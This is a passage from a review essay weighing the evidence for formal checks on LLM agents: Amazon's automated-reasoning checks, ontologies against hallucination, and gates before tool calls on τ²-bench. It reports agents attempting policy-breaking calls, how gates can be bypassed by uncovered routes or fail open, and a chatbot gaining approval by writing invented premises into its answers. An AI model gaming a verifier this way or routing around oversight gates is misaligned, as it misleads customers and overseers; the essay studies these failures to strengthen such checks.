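A passenger who was denied boarding on a flight that operated meets both conditions, so the rules imply that no such passenger can exist. When a test answer correctly said that this passenger could have a refund, the service returned Impossible and named the two rules. As with the voucher problem in the refund example, the remedy is to write the exceptions into the general rule. The verdict was wrong about the answer but useful to the reviewers. An and colleagues found that Impossible consistently pointed to subtle conflicts between rules, while TranslationAmbiguous and NoTranslations usually meant that a variable was missing or badly described.

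Reviewers can read the rules in SMT-LIB or in English sentences that ordinary software builds from templates, so no language model can distort them. They can also have the solver generate cases, then judge whether each one should be possible. The solver builds these cases directly from the rules, so a surprising case must come from the policy model. When reviewers ask a question in plain English, a surprising answer could instead come from an error in translating the question.

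Reading every variable and rule is practical only for short policies, since the service produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules from one 274-page document. AWS has since automated part of the work with a "fidelity report", which links each rule to the sentences that support it and scores how much of the document the rules cover and how accurately. In June 2026, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced two more tools. One rewrites variable descriptions to make ambiguous translations rarer, and the other works out the changes a policy needs to pass its owner's tests. This should save time, but a policy adjusted to pass certain tests may be correct only on those tests. An airline that uses the tool should hold back some questions to test the policy afterwards.

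### Do revised answers become true, or only provable?

The low recall matters less if the chatbot can turn a rejected answer into one that the service approves. An and colleagues tested this with vetted policies from six businesses. A language model used the service's feedback to revise each answer that was not Valid. The share of Valid answers rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds.

How well this worked depended on the first verdict. Within five rounds, 83% of the Invalid answers and 69% of the Satisfiable ones became Valid. The feedback on a Satisfiable answer includes one case where the answer is true and one where it is false, which shows the model what condition is missing. Only 25% of the ambiguous answers became Valid, and none of the Impossible ones did. Rewording an answer doesn't help much if the fault is in the policy model.

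Many of these revisions are probably improvements. In the park example, "No, $35.40 is not enough" could become "Yes, if you buy 15 credits", which is true and more helpful. But the service takes premises from the answer as well as from the question. For example, it translates "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park" with the $50 as a premise. A chatbot could therefore write "Since you have bought 15 credits, you can enter", which has the same premise and conclusion as the helpful version. This answer would be Valid even if the visitor had bought no credits. A developer can reduce this risk by comparing the premises in each approved answer with what the customer wrote and with the company's records.

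The 46% figure can't separate the two kinds of revision, because the same service gave the feedback and judged the results. A second experiment, on the ConditionalQA items with unvetted policies, also used other judges. The share of Valid answers rose from 10.5% to 19.2% after three rounds and 23.6% after ten. A panel of three LLM judges disagreed with about 43% of the service's approvals, or 10.1% of all answers. This overstates the problem, since a panel of this kind approved only a third of the correct answers in the main test. A more lenient judge rejected about a quarter of the approved answers.

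Only 14 of the revised answers have human labels. They respond to questions that the documents don't answer, so any approval is a mistake. Amazon's service approved one of the 14 after revision. The panel of LLM judges approved nine when it gave both the feedback and the verdicts, and three other methods approved all 14. The service is evidently much less likely than the judges to approve an invented answer. Nobody has checked its other new approvals against the documents by hand, so it is unknown how many were correct.

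## Do ontologies reduce hallucination?

Amazon advertises its checks as a way to minimise hallucinations, and similar claims appear in many papers on ontologies. Judging these claims first requires knowing which hallucinations a reasoner could detect.

### Four kinds of hallucination

*CuraView* (2026) describes a system for finding errors in medical text. Following an earlier survey, it separates factual hallucinations, which contradict established knowledge, from faithfulness hallucinations, which don't match the source document. A finer division is more useful for formal checks. Suppose a customer writes that the airline cancelled booking K7 on 3 May, and the agent summarises the message for a colleague.

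| Kind of hallucination | What the agent writes | What can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the ontology | The airline and the passenger each cancelled K7 | A consistency check |
| Contradicts the source | The airline cancelled K7 on 5 May | A consistency check, if the facts include the date in the message and an axiom allows only one date |
| Unsupported but consistent | The airline has offered a voucher | A test for entailment, which also rejects true claims that the facts don't cover |
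| Faithful to a wrong source | The airline cancelled K7 (in fact the passenger did) | Only another source, such as the booking record |

A consistency check that uses only the ontology detects only hallucinations that contradict the ontology. Tuan and Sanyal propose such a check for regulated industries, though their business platform does not yet check outputs. The check would accept any output unless the ontology entails that it is false, so an invented voucher would pass.

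A claim that contradicts the ontology may be true. The engine prototype by Magaña Vsevolodovna and Monti flags the statement that a battery causes an oil engine to fail. But a flat battery can stop an ordinary car from starting, so the toy ontology may be wrong here.

### Ontologies in the prompt

*Beyond Statistical Parroting* (Babaei Giglou, Burbach and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of putting an ontology in a model's prompt. It used the Pizza Ontology, a teaching example with 100 classes. The researchers wrote 60 questions from the ontology, dropped nine as flawed, and gave the other 51 to six open models of very different sizes, with and without the ontology in the prompt. A program scored each answer's similarity to a reference answer by comparing their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

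The ontology raised average similarity from 45.7% to 60.3% for the largest Qwen model but lowered it from 39.7% to 34.7% for the smallest. When the prompt contained the same axioms in a different notation, the smallest model's similarity fell to 12.7%. The ontology also lowered Llama-3.3-70B's score on questions that combine several conditions, from 46.2% to 36.0%.

These percentages are based on similarity between answers, so they are not shares of correct answers. When the team compared two human annotators' answers, the similarity method put their agreement at 48%, while GPT-4o, acting as a judge, put it at 76%. The team scored the models by similarity even though it thought GPT-4o was better at recognising agreement.

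Also, many of the questions are about the ontology rather than pizza. One is which pizzas have a thin and crispy base, and the expected answer is the three the ontology lists. A model without the ontology could name other thin-crust pizzas and score badly. The higher scores therefore mainly show that larger models can find an answer in a text they are given.

Tuan and Sanyal's 1,800-run experiment has a similar weakness, because the reference answers come from the same ontology that some of the agents received. But it usefully compares those agents with others that received ordinary text instead. Three models attempted each of 50 tasks three times under four conditions. The tasks came from five industries, including Vietnamese banking and insurance. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

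| What the agent received | Average score |
|---|---|
| No information about the industry | 0.58 |
| Eight paragraphs of plain text, from the same documents as the ontology | 0.83 |
| The ontology | 0.77 |
| The ontology, with a second step that graded the answer but did not change it | 0.80 |

All three models had significantly better metric accuracy and role consistency when given the ontology than when given no information. Metric accuracy measures whether the business figures in an answer fall within the ontology's ranges. For Claude, it rose from 0.37 to 0.74. Role consistency measures whether an agent reasons and writes as, say, a product manager would.

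Plain text did about as well as the ontology. For Claude, none of the differences was statistically significant, and the ontology's only significant advantage in any of the models was in Gemma's role consistency. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the information rather than its formal structure. Tuan and Sanyal point out that their text was unusually well organised, and that ordinary company documents might have done worse.

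The ontology helped most on the subjects the models knew least about. Claude's average gain was more than twice as large in the Vietnamese industries as in the English-language ones. On familiar subjects, the ontology could lower scores. On a question about the payment card industry's security standard, Claude scored 1.00 without the ontology and 0.42 with it. Claude Sonnet 4 graded all the answers, including its own, and the researchers had not yet compared its grades with those of human experts.

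Akinfaderin and Subramanian (2025) also put rules in a prompt in *VERAFI*. They work for AWS and used its Automated Reasoning service to translate accounting rules into logic. One rule defines return on assets as net income divided by average total assets. A Claude Sonnet 4 agent read the rules before answering questions about company filings. No solver checked its answers, even though the V in VERAFI stands for "Verified". The prompt printed in the paper contains only the English versions of the rules.

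The abstract reports that factual correctness rose from 52.4% to 94.7%, an 81% relative improvement. An ablation, which compares the system with and without certain parts, shows that most of this gain didn't come from the rules. The agent already reached 90.4% with a calculator, Python and web search, and the rules added 4.3 percentage points. The paper doesn't give the number of questions, but the retrieval hit rates are all multiples of 1/21, which suggests that there were 21. If so, the 4.3 points are worth less than one question. An LLM judge awarded the scores.

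*Rethinking LLM Verification* (Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues, 2026), a medical study, used a newer model, GPT-5.5, and questions that were not written from the ontology. The model wrote out its reasoning about a multiple-choice question and then judged each option separately as true, false or unknown. If it judged any option unknown, a program fetched definitions and synonyms from SNOMED CT, a large medical ontology, and the model judged all the options again. On 1,000 questions, the share of options judged correctly rose from 92.0% to 96.2%.

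This gain is probably real, but it is hard to tell how much of it came from the ontology. The score counts "unknown" as wrong, so a model gains whenever it replaces an "unknown" with a correct guess, and three of the four options are usually false. Writing out its reasoning without an ontology had already raised GPT-5.5's score by 4.2 points, the same amount as the second round did.

An airline can expect better answers about its unpublished refund rules if it adds them to the prompt, because the model can't have learned them in training. But these studies offer little reason to write the rules as an ontology if the airline will only use them in the prompt.

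### A reasoner that the model can query

An ontology's formal structure matters more when a program reasons with it. *OA-RAG* (Yang, Chen and Gao, 2026) lets a model query a reasoner while working on a question. The model can look up a concept, check whether the ontology entails a statement, or search for all concepts that meet certain conditions.

The first version of the test used 1,500 questions generated from three large ontologies about genes, food and medicine. The second version moved relations from the axioms into the concepts' text definitions, so the ontology still contained the information but the reasoner could no longer derive the answers. A final set of 6,781 questions came from existing medical tests. The table gives the share of questions that Qwen3.5-9B answered correctly.

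| Questions | Model alone | Model with the ontology tool |
|---|---|---|
| From the axioms, multiple choice | 63.6% | 79.9% |
| From the axioms, open | 9.2% | 62.0% |
| Relations moved into text, multiple choice | 63.9% | 73.7% |
| Relations moved into text, open | 9.4% | 23.2% |
| Existing medical questions | 84.7% | 84.9% |

The tool helped a great deal with open questions when the reasoner could derive the answer, and much less when the same information was available only as text. Part of that difference comes from search rather than logic, because relevant passages are harder to find than relations the program can query directly.

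On the existing medical questions, the tool made almost no difference. In one case, the model blamed a patient's liver damage on a blood transfusion, then used the tool to look up "Halothane hepatitis", found that the anaesthetic halothane causes it, and corrected its answer. Such corrections must have been rare or offset by new mistakes. The most likely cause of a patient's symptoms usually can't be deduced from a list of medical definitions.

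The system also has the language model label how well the ontology supports each answer. On the medical questions, about 5% of the answers that Qwen labelled "entailed" were wrong. An agent's developers should not treat such a label as if a reasoner had produced it.

The legal tests by Li and colleagues, described earlier, better isolate the effect of logic because the model had the relevant material with or without a solver. The model made far fewer mistakes when a solver applied the rules. A reasoner can therefore prevent errors when the answer follows from written rules in several steps, as in many refund decisions. It helps much less when the errors have other causes.

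### Checks on finished answers

Magaña Vsevolodovna and Monti built a prototype that checks a language model's answers with HermiT, an OWL reasoner. They write in their abstract that the results suggest "significant improvements" in factual accuracy, but they tested only a handful of examples and had no comparison group, so they can't show that hallucinations became rarer. The prototype also uses a simple classifier to assign every sentence to one of a fixed list of logical statements, so it would mistranslate a sentence that says anything else.

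*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes a system in real use, built at the University of Bamberg for an expert who writes reports on damaged medical devices. Before the model writes a section, a logic program checks whether the expert's notes contain enough information, such as the device's type, serial number and category. In tests, the program detected every missing item.

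A program compares the dates, numbers and identifiers in the finished report with those in the notes, and uses embeddings to compare whole statements. The system doesn't use logic for this check because free text is too varied to express in formulas. The comparison can catch a report that changes the identifier BF-1HTJ0 to BF-1HTJO, replacing the final zero with a letter. An ontology of medical devices would not catch this error, because both look like valid identifiers.

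In tests with planted errors, the program detected 83% of false values and 72% of false statements. Sigloch and Benzmüller included correct statements as controls but report no false-alarm rate. Orzechowski and colleagues found that planted errors can make a check look much better than it is. The expert completed three reports with the system in 30% less time on average than three similar reports without it, although the final review took twice as long. Nobody measured whether the finished reports contained fewer errors.

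*VeriSim* (2026) compares hallucination rates with an ontology-based check, a simpler check and no check. It describes a system in which language models play patients so that developers can test medical AI. A hallucination here is a symptom that doesn't belong to the patient's condition. With no check, 24.2% of responses contained a hallucination. A check that relied only on a prompt reduced this to 17.8%, and one that also retrieved information from UMLS, a large collection of medical vocabularies, reduced it to 6.7%. An LLM judge assessed 2,100 conversations, and human annotators confirmed its reliability on 300 of them.

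This is a large reduction, but the prompt-only check did not have the medical information, so the comparison can't show how much of the reduction came from that information and how much from the way the system used it. The task is also unusually well suited to a check, because the simulated patient's condition is known in advance and a program can treat any symptom outside it as invented. In a real patient, such a symptom may come from a second, undiagnosed illness.

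The strongest evidence for formal checks on answers comes from finance. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) describes a program that checks numerical claims about company accounts using filings in XBRL, a format that labels each figure with a concept, a period and a unit, and records how the figures add up. XBRL does a similar job to an OWL ontology, though it isn't one. The program takes the figures from the filing, and the formula from the question, the filing or a list of standard definitions. The solver Z3 then tests whether the model's answer agrees with them to within rounding. If the program can't establish a figure or a formula, it gives no verdict.

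For example, Apple's operating expenses in its 2025 financial year were $34,550 million for research and $27,601 million for sales and administration, or $62,151 million in total. A model that read the wrong column might answer $57,467 million, the total for 2024. That number has the right type and comes from the right document, so a type constraint would accept it. The solver would reject it because it doesn't equal the sum of the two 2025 figures.

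Hall and colleagues tested the program on answers from six models rather than on planted errors. None of the answers the program accepted was wrong, among those whose correctness they could determine. The table shows the results for GPT-5.5, the strongest of the models, with an LLM judge for comparison.

| Test | Questions | Correct answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | No verdict | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted by the LLM judge |
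|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBRLFiling | 600 | 560 | 37 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| FinanceBench | 67 | 34 | 6 | 20 | 0 | 9 |
| TAT-DQA | 403 | 282 | 28 | 80 | 0 | 31 |

On TAT-DQA, the judge accepted nearly every answer, including about 370 correct ones. The formal check accepted 31 fewer wrong answers than the judge, but also about 90 fewer correct ones. The formal check is the better choice if accepting a wrong answer is more than about three times as bad as failing to accept a correct one, which seems a reasonable assumption for company accounts.

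All three tests favour the program somewhat. The researchers wrote the XBRLFiling questions from the calculations that companies declare in their filings, and the program uses the same declarations to find its formulas. Nineteen of the 59 metrics it defines are specific to FinanceBench. The researchers kept only the TAT-DQA questions for which XBRL data existed. On less suitable questions, the program would probably give no verdict much more often.

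The results still support using a formal check where complete, labelled records exist and the question has a definite formula. An airline's payment records may meet these conditions, so a check could reliably catch a wrong refund amount, but a customer's account of what happened at the gate does not meet them.

### Fewer hallucinations or fewer answers?

Like Amazon's soundness rate, a hallucination rate measured as a share of all questions can improve just because the system gives fewer answers. If a check blocks half of an agent's answers at random, the rate halves, but the answers customers get are wrong as often as before. A study should therefore report both how many of the delivered answers are wrong and how many correct answers the check blocked, as Hall and colleagues do.

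If the system revises rejected answers instead of blocking them, the study also needs a comparison with a plain retry. In an exploratory test on XBRLFiling, Hall and colleagues found that a general request to revise fixed between 6.5% and 26.1% of rejected wrong answers, depending on the model. One attempt with feedback from the solver fixed between 40.5% and 57.0%. These results come from different sets of answers, so the comparison is only suggestive. The feedback can also include the filed figures and the formula, so some of the gain may come from nearly revealing the answer to the model.

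The case for revision is weaker elsewhere. In the UniProt experiment, naming the violated axiom did not detectably improve accuracy over simply asking the model to check again. Nobody has established how many of the answers newly approved in Amazon's revision loop were true.

The results also depend on how capable the model is. On XBRLFiling, the check rejected 231 wrong answers and 63 correct ones from Qwen3-30B. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, made only three mistakes in 600 questions. The check caught all three but also rejected 37 correct answers. GPT-5.5 is the most capable model in any of these studies, and newer models have since overtaken it, so a check now has even fewer errors to catch on questions like these.

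Better models will still need information that they can't have learned in training. For example, a model's training data won't include a change that an airline made to its voucher policy last week, so a refund agent will still need access to the current rules. If the agent also applies those rules more reliably than older models did, the airline will gain more from keeping the rules up to date than from checking each answer against them.

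## Can a check before each tool call prevent wrong actions?

To check an answer, a program first has to translate it into logic, and the translation can be wrong. To act, an agent produces a tool call, such as *cancel_reservation* with the booking number K9. The call already has a name, fields and values, so there is much less to translate, and the program checks the same call that will run.

The program can also look up the booking in the airline's database instead of relying on what the customer or the model says about it. A false statement by the customer then can't affect any condition that the program checks against the database. This guarantee is stronger than one about sentences, but it covers only whether the call follows the airline's rules, not whether the customer wanted it. If the model misreads a request to cancel K9 and calls the tool for K8, the check allows the call if the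 rules allow K8 to be cancelled.

### One cancellation rule as a gate

In the notation of Reddy and colleagues, a gate is a function

g(tool, arguments, state) → {allow, reject}.

The airline in their test, τ²-bench, has a strict cancellation policy. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, turn it into conditions that a program can test. The agent may cancel a booking only if the passenger has not yet flown any part of it and at least one of the other conditions holds. With b for the booking and ∨ for "or", the gate allows the call exactly when

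¬Flown(b) ∧ (Business(b) ∨ CancelledByAirline(b) ∨ BookedWithin24Hours(b) ∨ (Insured(b) ∧ CoveredReason(b))).

Covered reasons are those related to health or weather. Suppose a customer writes, "I booked K9 by mistake this morning. Please cancel it." The agent proposes the cancellation call, and the gate reads the booking.

| Condition | What the database shows for K9 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| No part flown | The first flight leaves next week | Yes |
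| Business class | Economy | No |
| Airline cancelled the flight | The flight is on schedule | No |
| Booked within 24 hours | Booked three days ago | No |
| Insured, with a covered reason | No insurance | No |

The gate rejects the call and returns the reason, so the agent can explain the refusal to the customer. The words "this morning" do not affect the result because the gate never reads them. In one τ²-bench task, a customer lies in this way to get a forbidden cancellation. Reddy and colleagues' agents handled it correctly in all 16 attempts with gates and in at most one of 16 without them.

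The insurance condition is harder to check. The database records whether the customer has insurance, but the reason for cancelling appears only in the conversation. The gate therefore depends again on what a model extracts from text, and on whether the customer gave the real reason.

Developers also have to decide what happens if the gate crashes, for instance because a booking has no date. A *fail-open* gate lets the call through, while a *fail-closed* gate blocks it. Reddy and colleagues chose fail-open so that bugs in their gates would not block legitimate calls. This is reasonable in an experiment, but it lets a forbidden call run whenever the gate crashes. An agent that pays out money should probably fail closed, even though customers would have to wait during a database failure.

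### Four gates on fifty airline tasks

In τ²-bench, a language model plays the customer, and a program grades each run mainly by whether the simulated database ends in the right state. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) reports that 24 of the 50 airline tasks require the agent to refuse a request and 26 require it to act. An agent that refused everything could therefore pass at most about half of the tasks.

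Reddy and colleagues wrote four gates to prevent the silent failures described earlier, which made up 78% of GPT-4o-mini's failures. One applies the cancellation rule, one checks baggage allowances, one stops the agent from changing the number of passengers, and one stops it from changing a record it has not read.

| Agent | Runs per condition | Success without gates | Success with gates | Gain in percentage points (95% interval) |
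|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% | 12.4 (4.0 to 21.2) |
| GPT-4o-mini, replication | 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% | 12.3 (4.1 to 21.3) |
| GPT-5.2 | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% | 10.4 (0.4 to 20.8) |

The gates also made GPT-4o-mini more consistent. The share of tasks it solved in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks on which a gate blocked something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks, the change was small enough to be due to chance.

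GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, still attempted calls that broke the rules, and the gates blocked at least one in 43 of its 250 runs. Reddy and colleagues call the GPT-5.2 result suggestive because they did not repeat the experiment, and the interval nearly includes zero. The gates seem to have made GPT-5.2 perform worse on three tasks.

They also checked whether each blocked call deserved it, by comparing it with the benchmark's reference solution. The last column gives the change in success when they removed one gate from a set of five. (The fifth, for basic economy tickets, was not part of the main experiment.)

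| Gate | Calls blocked | Rightly blocked | Change in success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 (100%) | −2 |
| Read before changing | 90 | 70 (78%) | +3 |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 (5%) | +3 |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 (83%) | +6 |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 (100%) | +4 |

Reddy and colleagues conclude that the cancellation gate accounted for nearly all the improvement, because it was the only one whose removal lowered success. But removing it lowered success by only 2 points, which is hard to reconcile with a total gain of 12, and the table has no margins of error. The figures for precision are clearer. The baggage gate is deterministic, so it always made the same decision about the same call, but 40 of the 42 calls it blocked were legitimate.

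Gates didn't help where the tools already enforced the rules. In τ²-bench's retail tasks, the cancellation tool itself rejects an order that is no longer pending. With gates, success on these tasks went from 40 of 64 runs to 37. The difference could be chance, although a bug in one gate explains much of it. On BFCL, a general test of tool use, a gate never blocked anything in 200 tasks. An airline that controls its own tools can put the cancellation rule directly into the cancellation tool.

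The gain depends heavily on the tasks. It was 30 points instead of 12 on eight tasks chosen because they invite these violations. The researchers wrote the gates and tested them on the same set of tasks, and they did not test whether emphasising the rules in the prompt would have worked as well. Part of the gain may come from the explanations the agent received after each rejection.

### Rules that depend on the conversation

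Kang and colleagues classify about two-thirds of the airline policy's requirements as procedural. For example, the agent must offer insurance and get the customer's explicit consent before booking a flight. A check that uses only the tool call and the database cannot verify that the agent took these steps.

Kang and colleagues compared two kinds of check. ToolGuard is a set of Python functions without access to the conversation. POLICYGUARD is a language model that reads the whole conversation and the policy before each call that would change the database. The table shows the share of airline tasks that each agent solved in all four attempts.

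| Agent | No check | ToolGuard | POLICYGUARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

ToolGuard made two of the three agents worse because it blocked too many legitimate calls. Among tasks that required an action, the share that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all four attempts fell from 50% to 19%. When the researchers hid the conversation from the checking model in a version of POLICYGUARD, none of the 104 runs that required an action succeeded.

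POLICYGUARD's gains for individual agents are uncertain, though the pooled results support an overall improvement. Its main drawback is that a language model makes the decision, so it is no longer guaranteed to block a given violation. An airline could use its database gate for conditions that can be checked against the database, and a model only for the rest.

### Looking at more than one call

Three newer designs extend gates. FORGE (Palumbo and colleagues) checks each call against the history of the run. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the agent write a plan and verify it before any tool runs. *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents* (Zhou, Butler and colleagues, 2026) builds the rules of an ontology into the tools.

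| | FORGE | SOTERIA | Ontology compiled into tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Datalog rules over the messages, calls and results so far | A proof about the plan, then a gate on each call | Tools that refuse to write data that break the ontology's rules |
| Main result | Success on airline tasks rose from 74.7% to 81.5% | No violations of the formal rules on 207 tasks with any of four models | F1 of 0.826 for facts extracted from 30 chemistry papers |
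| What people supply | Several dozen rules per domain, and a connection to the agent's software | A few hours' work per benchmark on 24 to 41 formulas | The ontology, general prompts and a library of basic functions |

**FORGE** records every message, tool call and result in a graph, with links that show what may have influenced what. Its rules can follow these links over any number of steps. For example, a rule can allow a coding agent to publish its code only if a security scan has passed after every recent edit. A scan run before the edits does not satisfy this rule, because the graph then has no path from the edits to the scan.

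The researchers tested FORGE on τ²-bench with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the 33 airline task-model pairs where FORGE blocked at least one call, success rose from 38.6% to 69.7%. In the other 117 pairs, success was 84.8% with and without FORGE. GPT-5.2's overall success rose from 63.0% to 77.5%. This makes Reddy and colleagues' unreplicated result for the same model more believable, although the two studies used different rules and simulated customers. FORGE typically took less than a millisecond to make a decision.

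FORGE can read the conversation, but only crudely. Its airline rules accept the customer's confirmation from anywhere in the relevant conversation and do not tie it to a particular booking, so a "yes" to one change might count as consent to another. Kang and colleagues, who call the system PCAS, also criticise its airline policy for using keyword searches to recognise what customers mean, which fails when a customer phrases the same thing differently.

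SOTERIA represents a plan as a graph of steps and branches. In one of the paper's examples, a plan looks up a reservation, checks whether the customer booked it within 24 hours, and then cancels it or refuses. The policy also requires the agent to check that the passenger has not already flown. The verification tool Dafny examines every path through the plan, finds one that reaches the cancellation without this check, and rejects the plan. The agent gets up to eight attempts to repair it.

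The agent may still depart from a correct plan, so SOTERIA also has a gate that checks every call. With verified plans but no gate, GPT-5.4-mini committed 12 violations on the airline tasks and Gemini 3 Flash committed 22. Adding the gate reduced both counts to zero. The plan mainly helps by showing the agent what else it can do after the gate blocks a call.

For Claude Opus 4.6, the table shows the share of tasks completed, including those in which the agent broke a rule. Toolathlon is a set of long tasks with files and documents.

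| Tasks | No checks | SOTERIA |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench airline | 64.0% | 88.0% |
| τ²-bench retail | 53.5% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon | 30.2% | 18.6% |

On Toolathlon, the agent completed fewer tasks with SOTERIA. The reported success rate still rose from 11.6% to 18.6%, because it counts only runs without a violation. Which measure matters more depends on how harmful the violations are. One Toolathlon rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it, and breaking that rule often does no damage. SOTERIA also raised the average cost of an airline task with Claude Opus 4.6 from $0.32 to $0.80, because the agent writes a new plan at each turn of the conversation.

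The gate enforces the same formulas that define a violation, so the absence of violations is less impressive than it sounds. He and colleagues also corrected some of these formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results. Their work on the formulas took only a few hours per benchmark, but the benchmark policies are short and tidy compared with a real airline's.

**Compiling an ontology into tools** prevents a different kind of error. Zhou and colleagues, a team led from the University of Cambridge, use a language model to turn a chemistry ontology into tools. A second agent reads papers about metal–organic polyhedra (cage-shaped molecules) and can add facts to the database only through these tools. For example, the tool that records a temperature checks the number and the unit before writing. If the check fails, the agent receives an explanation and can try again. When the researchers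 switched these explanations off, the agent's records of synthesis steps became much less complete.

About 16% of what the system extracted was wrong when compared with hand-made reference records (precision 0.844), even though the agent could write only through the tools. The system also missed 42% of the chemicals used in reactions. The team tested only one subject area and has not yet measured how well the method works when the ontology changes.

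### Gates as a product

Companies can already buy gates of this kind. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025) announced a preview of AgentCore Policy in December 2025, and AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced its full release the following March. A gateway between the agent and its tools intercepts each call and allows or blocks it. The gateway runs outside the agent's code, so the agent cannot override its decisions.

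The rules are written in Cedar, an open-source language for specifying who may take which action on which resource, and under what conditions. Customers can write a rule in English and have the service convert it to Cedar. In VentureBeat's *aws goes beyond prompt level safety with automated reasoning in agentcore*, an AWS representative described a typical rule that lets an agent refund up to $100 and sends larger requests to a person. This rule needs no ontology because the gate only compares one number in the call with a limit.

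Customers can also have the service log its decisions without enforcing them, which AWS recommends for testing a new policy. Such a trial could have exposed the baggage gate that was wrong 95% of the time. AWS later added rules about sequences of calls, which are written in a new language called Dogwood and described in *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*. Neither release announcement reports how many wrong actions the service stops or how many legitimate ones it blocks.

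AWS Greenlight, which is still in preview, adds a check on the rules themselves. A language model drafts the rules from a company's procedures and records. Greenlight then uses logic to flag conflicting rules, and the company can see which past calls a proposed change would have blocked. By default, it denies access to any tool that nobody has approved. Delta Air Lines plans to use Greenlight to verify that its agents follow airline policies, according to Pogorelec.

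CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), a Chinese trade-press article, quotes the analyst Frank Dickson on how Greenlight differs from earlier gates. Greenlight's solver searches the possible orders of calls before the rules take effect, so it can find permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together, such as access to customer data and access to outside email.

Dickson also praises AWS for documenting the limits. The analysis assumes that tools correctly report what they did, so the proof does not cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". A rule written for one spelling of a value does not apply to another spelling. Dickson adds that, as with any ontology, mathematics can show that a rulebook is consistent but not that it is right.

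### What a gate leaves uncovered

Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that a call that breaks the formal policy never runs, provided that every relevant call passes through the gate and the gate receives correct facts. Both conditions can fail. For example, FORGE does not detect a network connection that an agent's code opens by a route the developers have not covered. An airline can reduce this risk by giving the password to its payment system only to the gateway, not to the agent.

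Blocking a wrong action doesn't make the agent find the right one. On one of the airline tasks, the same gate kept blocking GPT-4o-mini, which failed all five attempts. A gate also can't make an agent take a step it has left out. If a customer is owed a refund and the agent never proposes the payment, there is no call to check. SOTERIA can detect some omissions because it checks the plan for required later steps and looks for unfinished ones at the end. With an ordinary gate, a separate program would have to search for unpaid refunds.

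A gate does not enforce a rule that nobody has encoded. The τ²-bench policies allow the agent only one tool call at a time, but FORGE's formal version of the policies omits this rule. In the airline tests, the agents made several calls at once in about 34% of the turns where they used tools, with or without FORGE.

A benchmark can also miss such violations. In 17 of 1,368 retail runs without FORGE, the agent looked up products before verifying the customer's identity, which the policy forbids. Thirteen of those runs still received full marks because the final database was correct. An airline that judges its agent only by the final state of its bookings would overlook the same kind of mistake, so it also needs to compare the record of calls with the written policy, including the parts its gates do not cover.

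## Do the checks hold when a model writes the rules or an attacker writes the input?

In most of the gate experiments described so far, people wrote or corrected the rules, and the simulated customers sometimes lied but did not try to take control of the agent. But writing rules by hand is slow, so many companies will want a language model to do it. An agent that reads emails and documents will also probably read one written by an attacker at some point.

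### From a policy document to a gate

Min-Young Yu, Tony Kim and Jang Won Choi describe a compiler that turns a written policy into gates in *NOMOS*. It works in four passes:

1. *Parse.* Ordinary code splits the policy into clauses.
2. *Extract.* A language model turns each clause into candidate rules, and repeats this five times.
3. *Resolve.* Ordinary code tests whether each candidate can work, repairs or rejects those that can't, and keeps the rules that most of the five runs produced.
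4. *Materialise.* Ordinary code writes the remaining rules to a file, each with the sentence it came from, and reports every repair and rejection.

The model has little freedom when it writes rules. People write a list of conditions that a program can test, such as "the booking is in basic economy". For each condition, they note which arguments of a tool call it depends on and which tools can change its result. The model only chooses a condition from this list and selects the tools the rule applies to. In an earlier version, the model wrote rules freely, and some were reversed, blocking what the policy allowed. This error disappeared when the model had to use the list.

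Each rule is either a prohibition, which blocks a call while its condition holds, or a precondition, which blocks a call until its condition holds. If a fact is missing, a prohibition lets the call through, while a precondition blocks it. The compiler therefore uses preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorisation.

### Rules that can't work

Yu, Kim and Choi used Gemma-4-26B, a small open model, to compile the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench, the simulated customer-service test. The model produced 79 candidate rules for airline and 53 for retail, many with structural defects.

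| Defect | Example | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tools that would satisfy it | "Authenticate the user first" blocks the two tools that authenticate users | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands confirmation for reading | The agent needs the customer's approval to check a flight's status | 5 | 0 |
| The rule reads an argument that the tool lacks | A rule about insurance applies to the tool for changing flights, which has no insurance field | 8 | 1 |
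| No tool can satisfy the rule | The rule demands authentication, but the airline agent has no tool for it | 5 | 0 |
| The rule applies to every tool | A rule about compensation names no particular tool | 11 | 2 |
| **Total** | | **29 (37%)** | **7 (13%)** |

The authentication rule would have stopped every conversation in the shop, because it required the agent to authenticate the customer before using the tools for authenticating customers. The compiler repairs the rule by removing those two tools from the list of blocked ones. It finds such defects using only the rule, the list of tools with their arguments, and the notes that people wrote about each condition, without a solver or another language model. After repairs, rejections and the removal of duplicates, ten airline rules and five retail rules remained.

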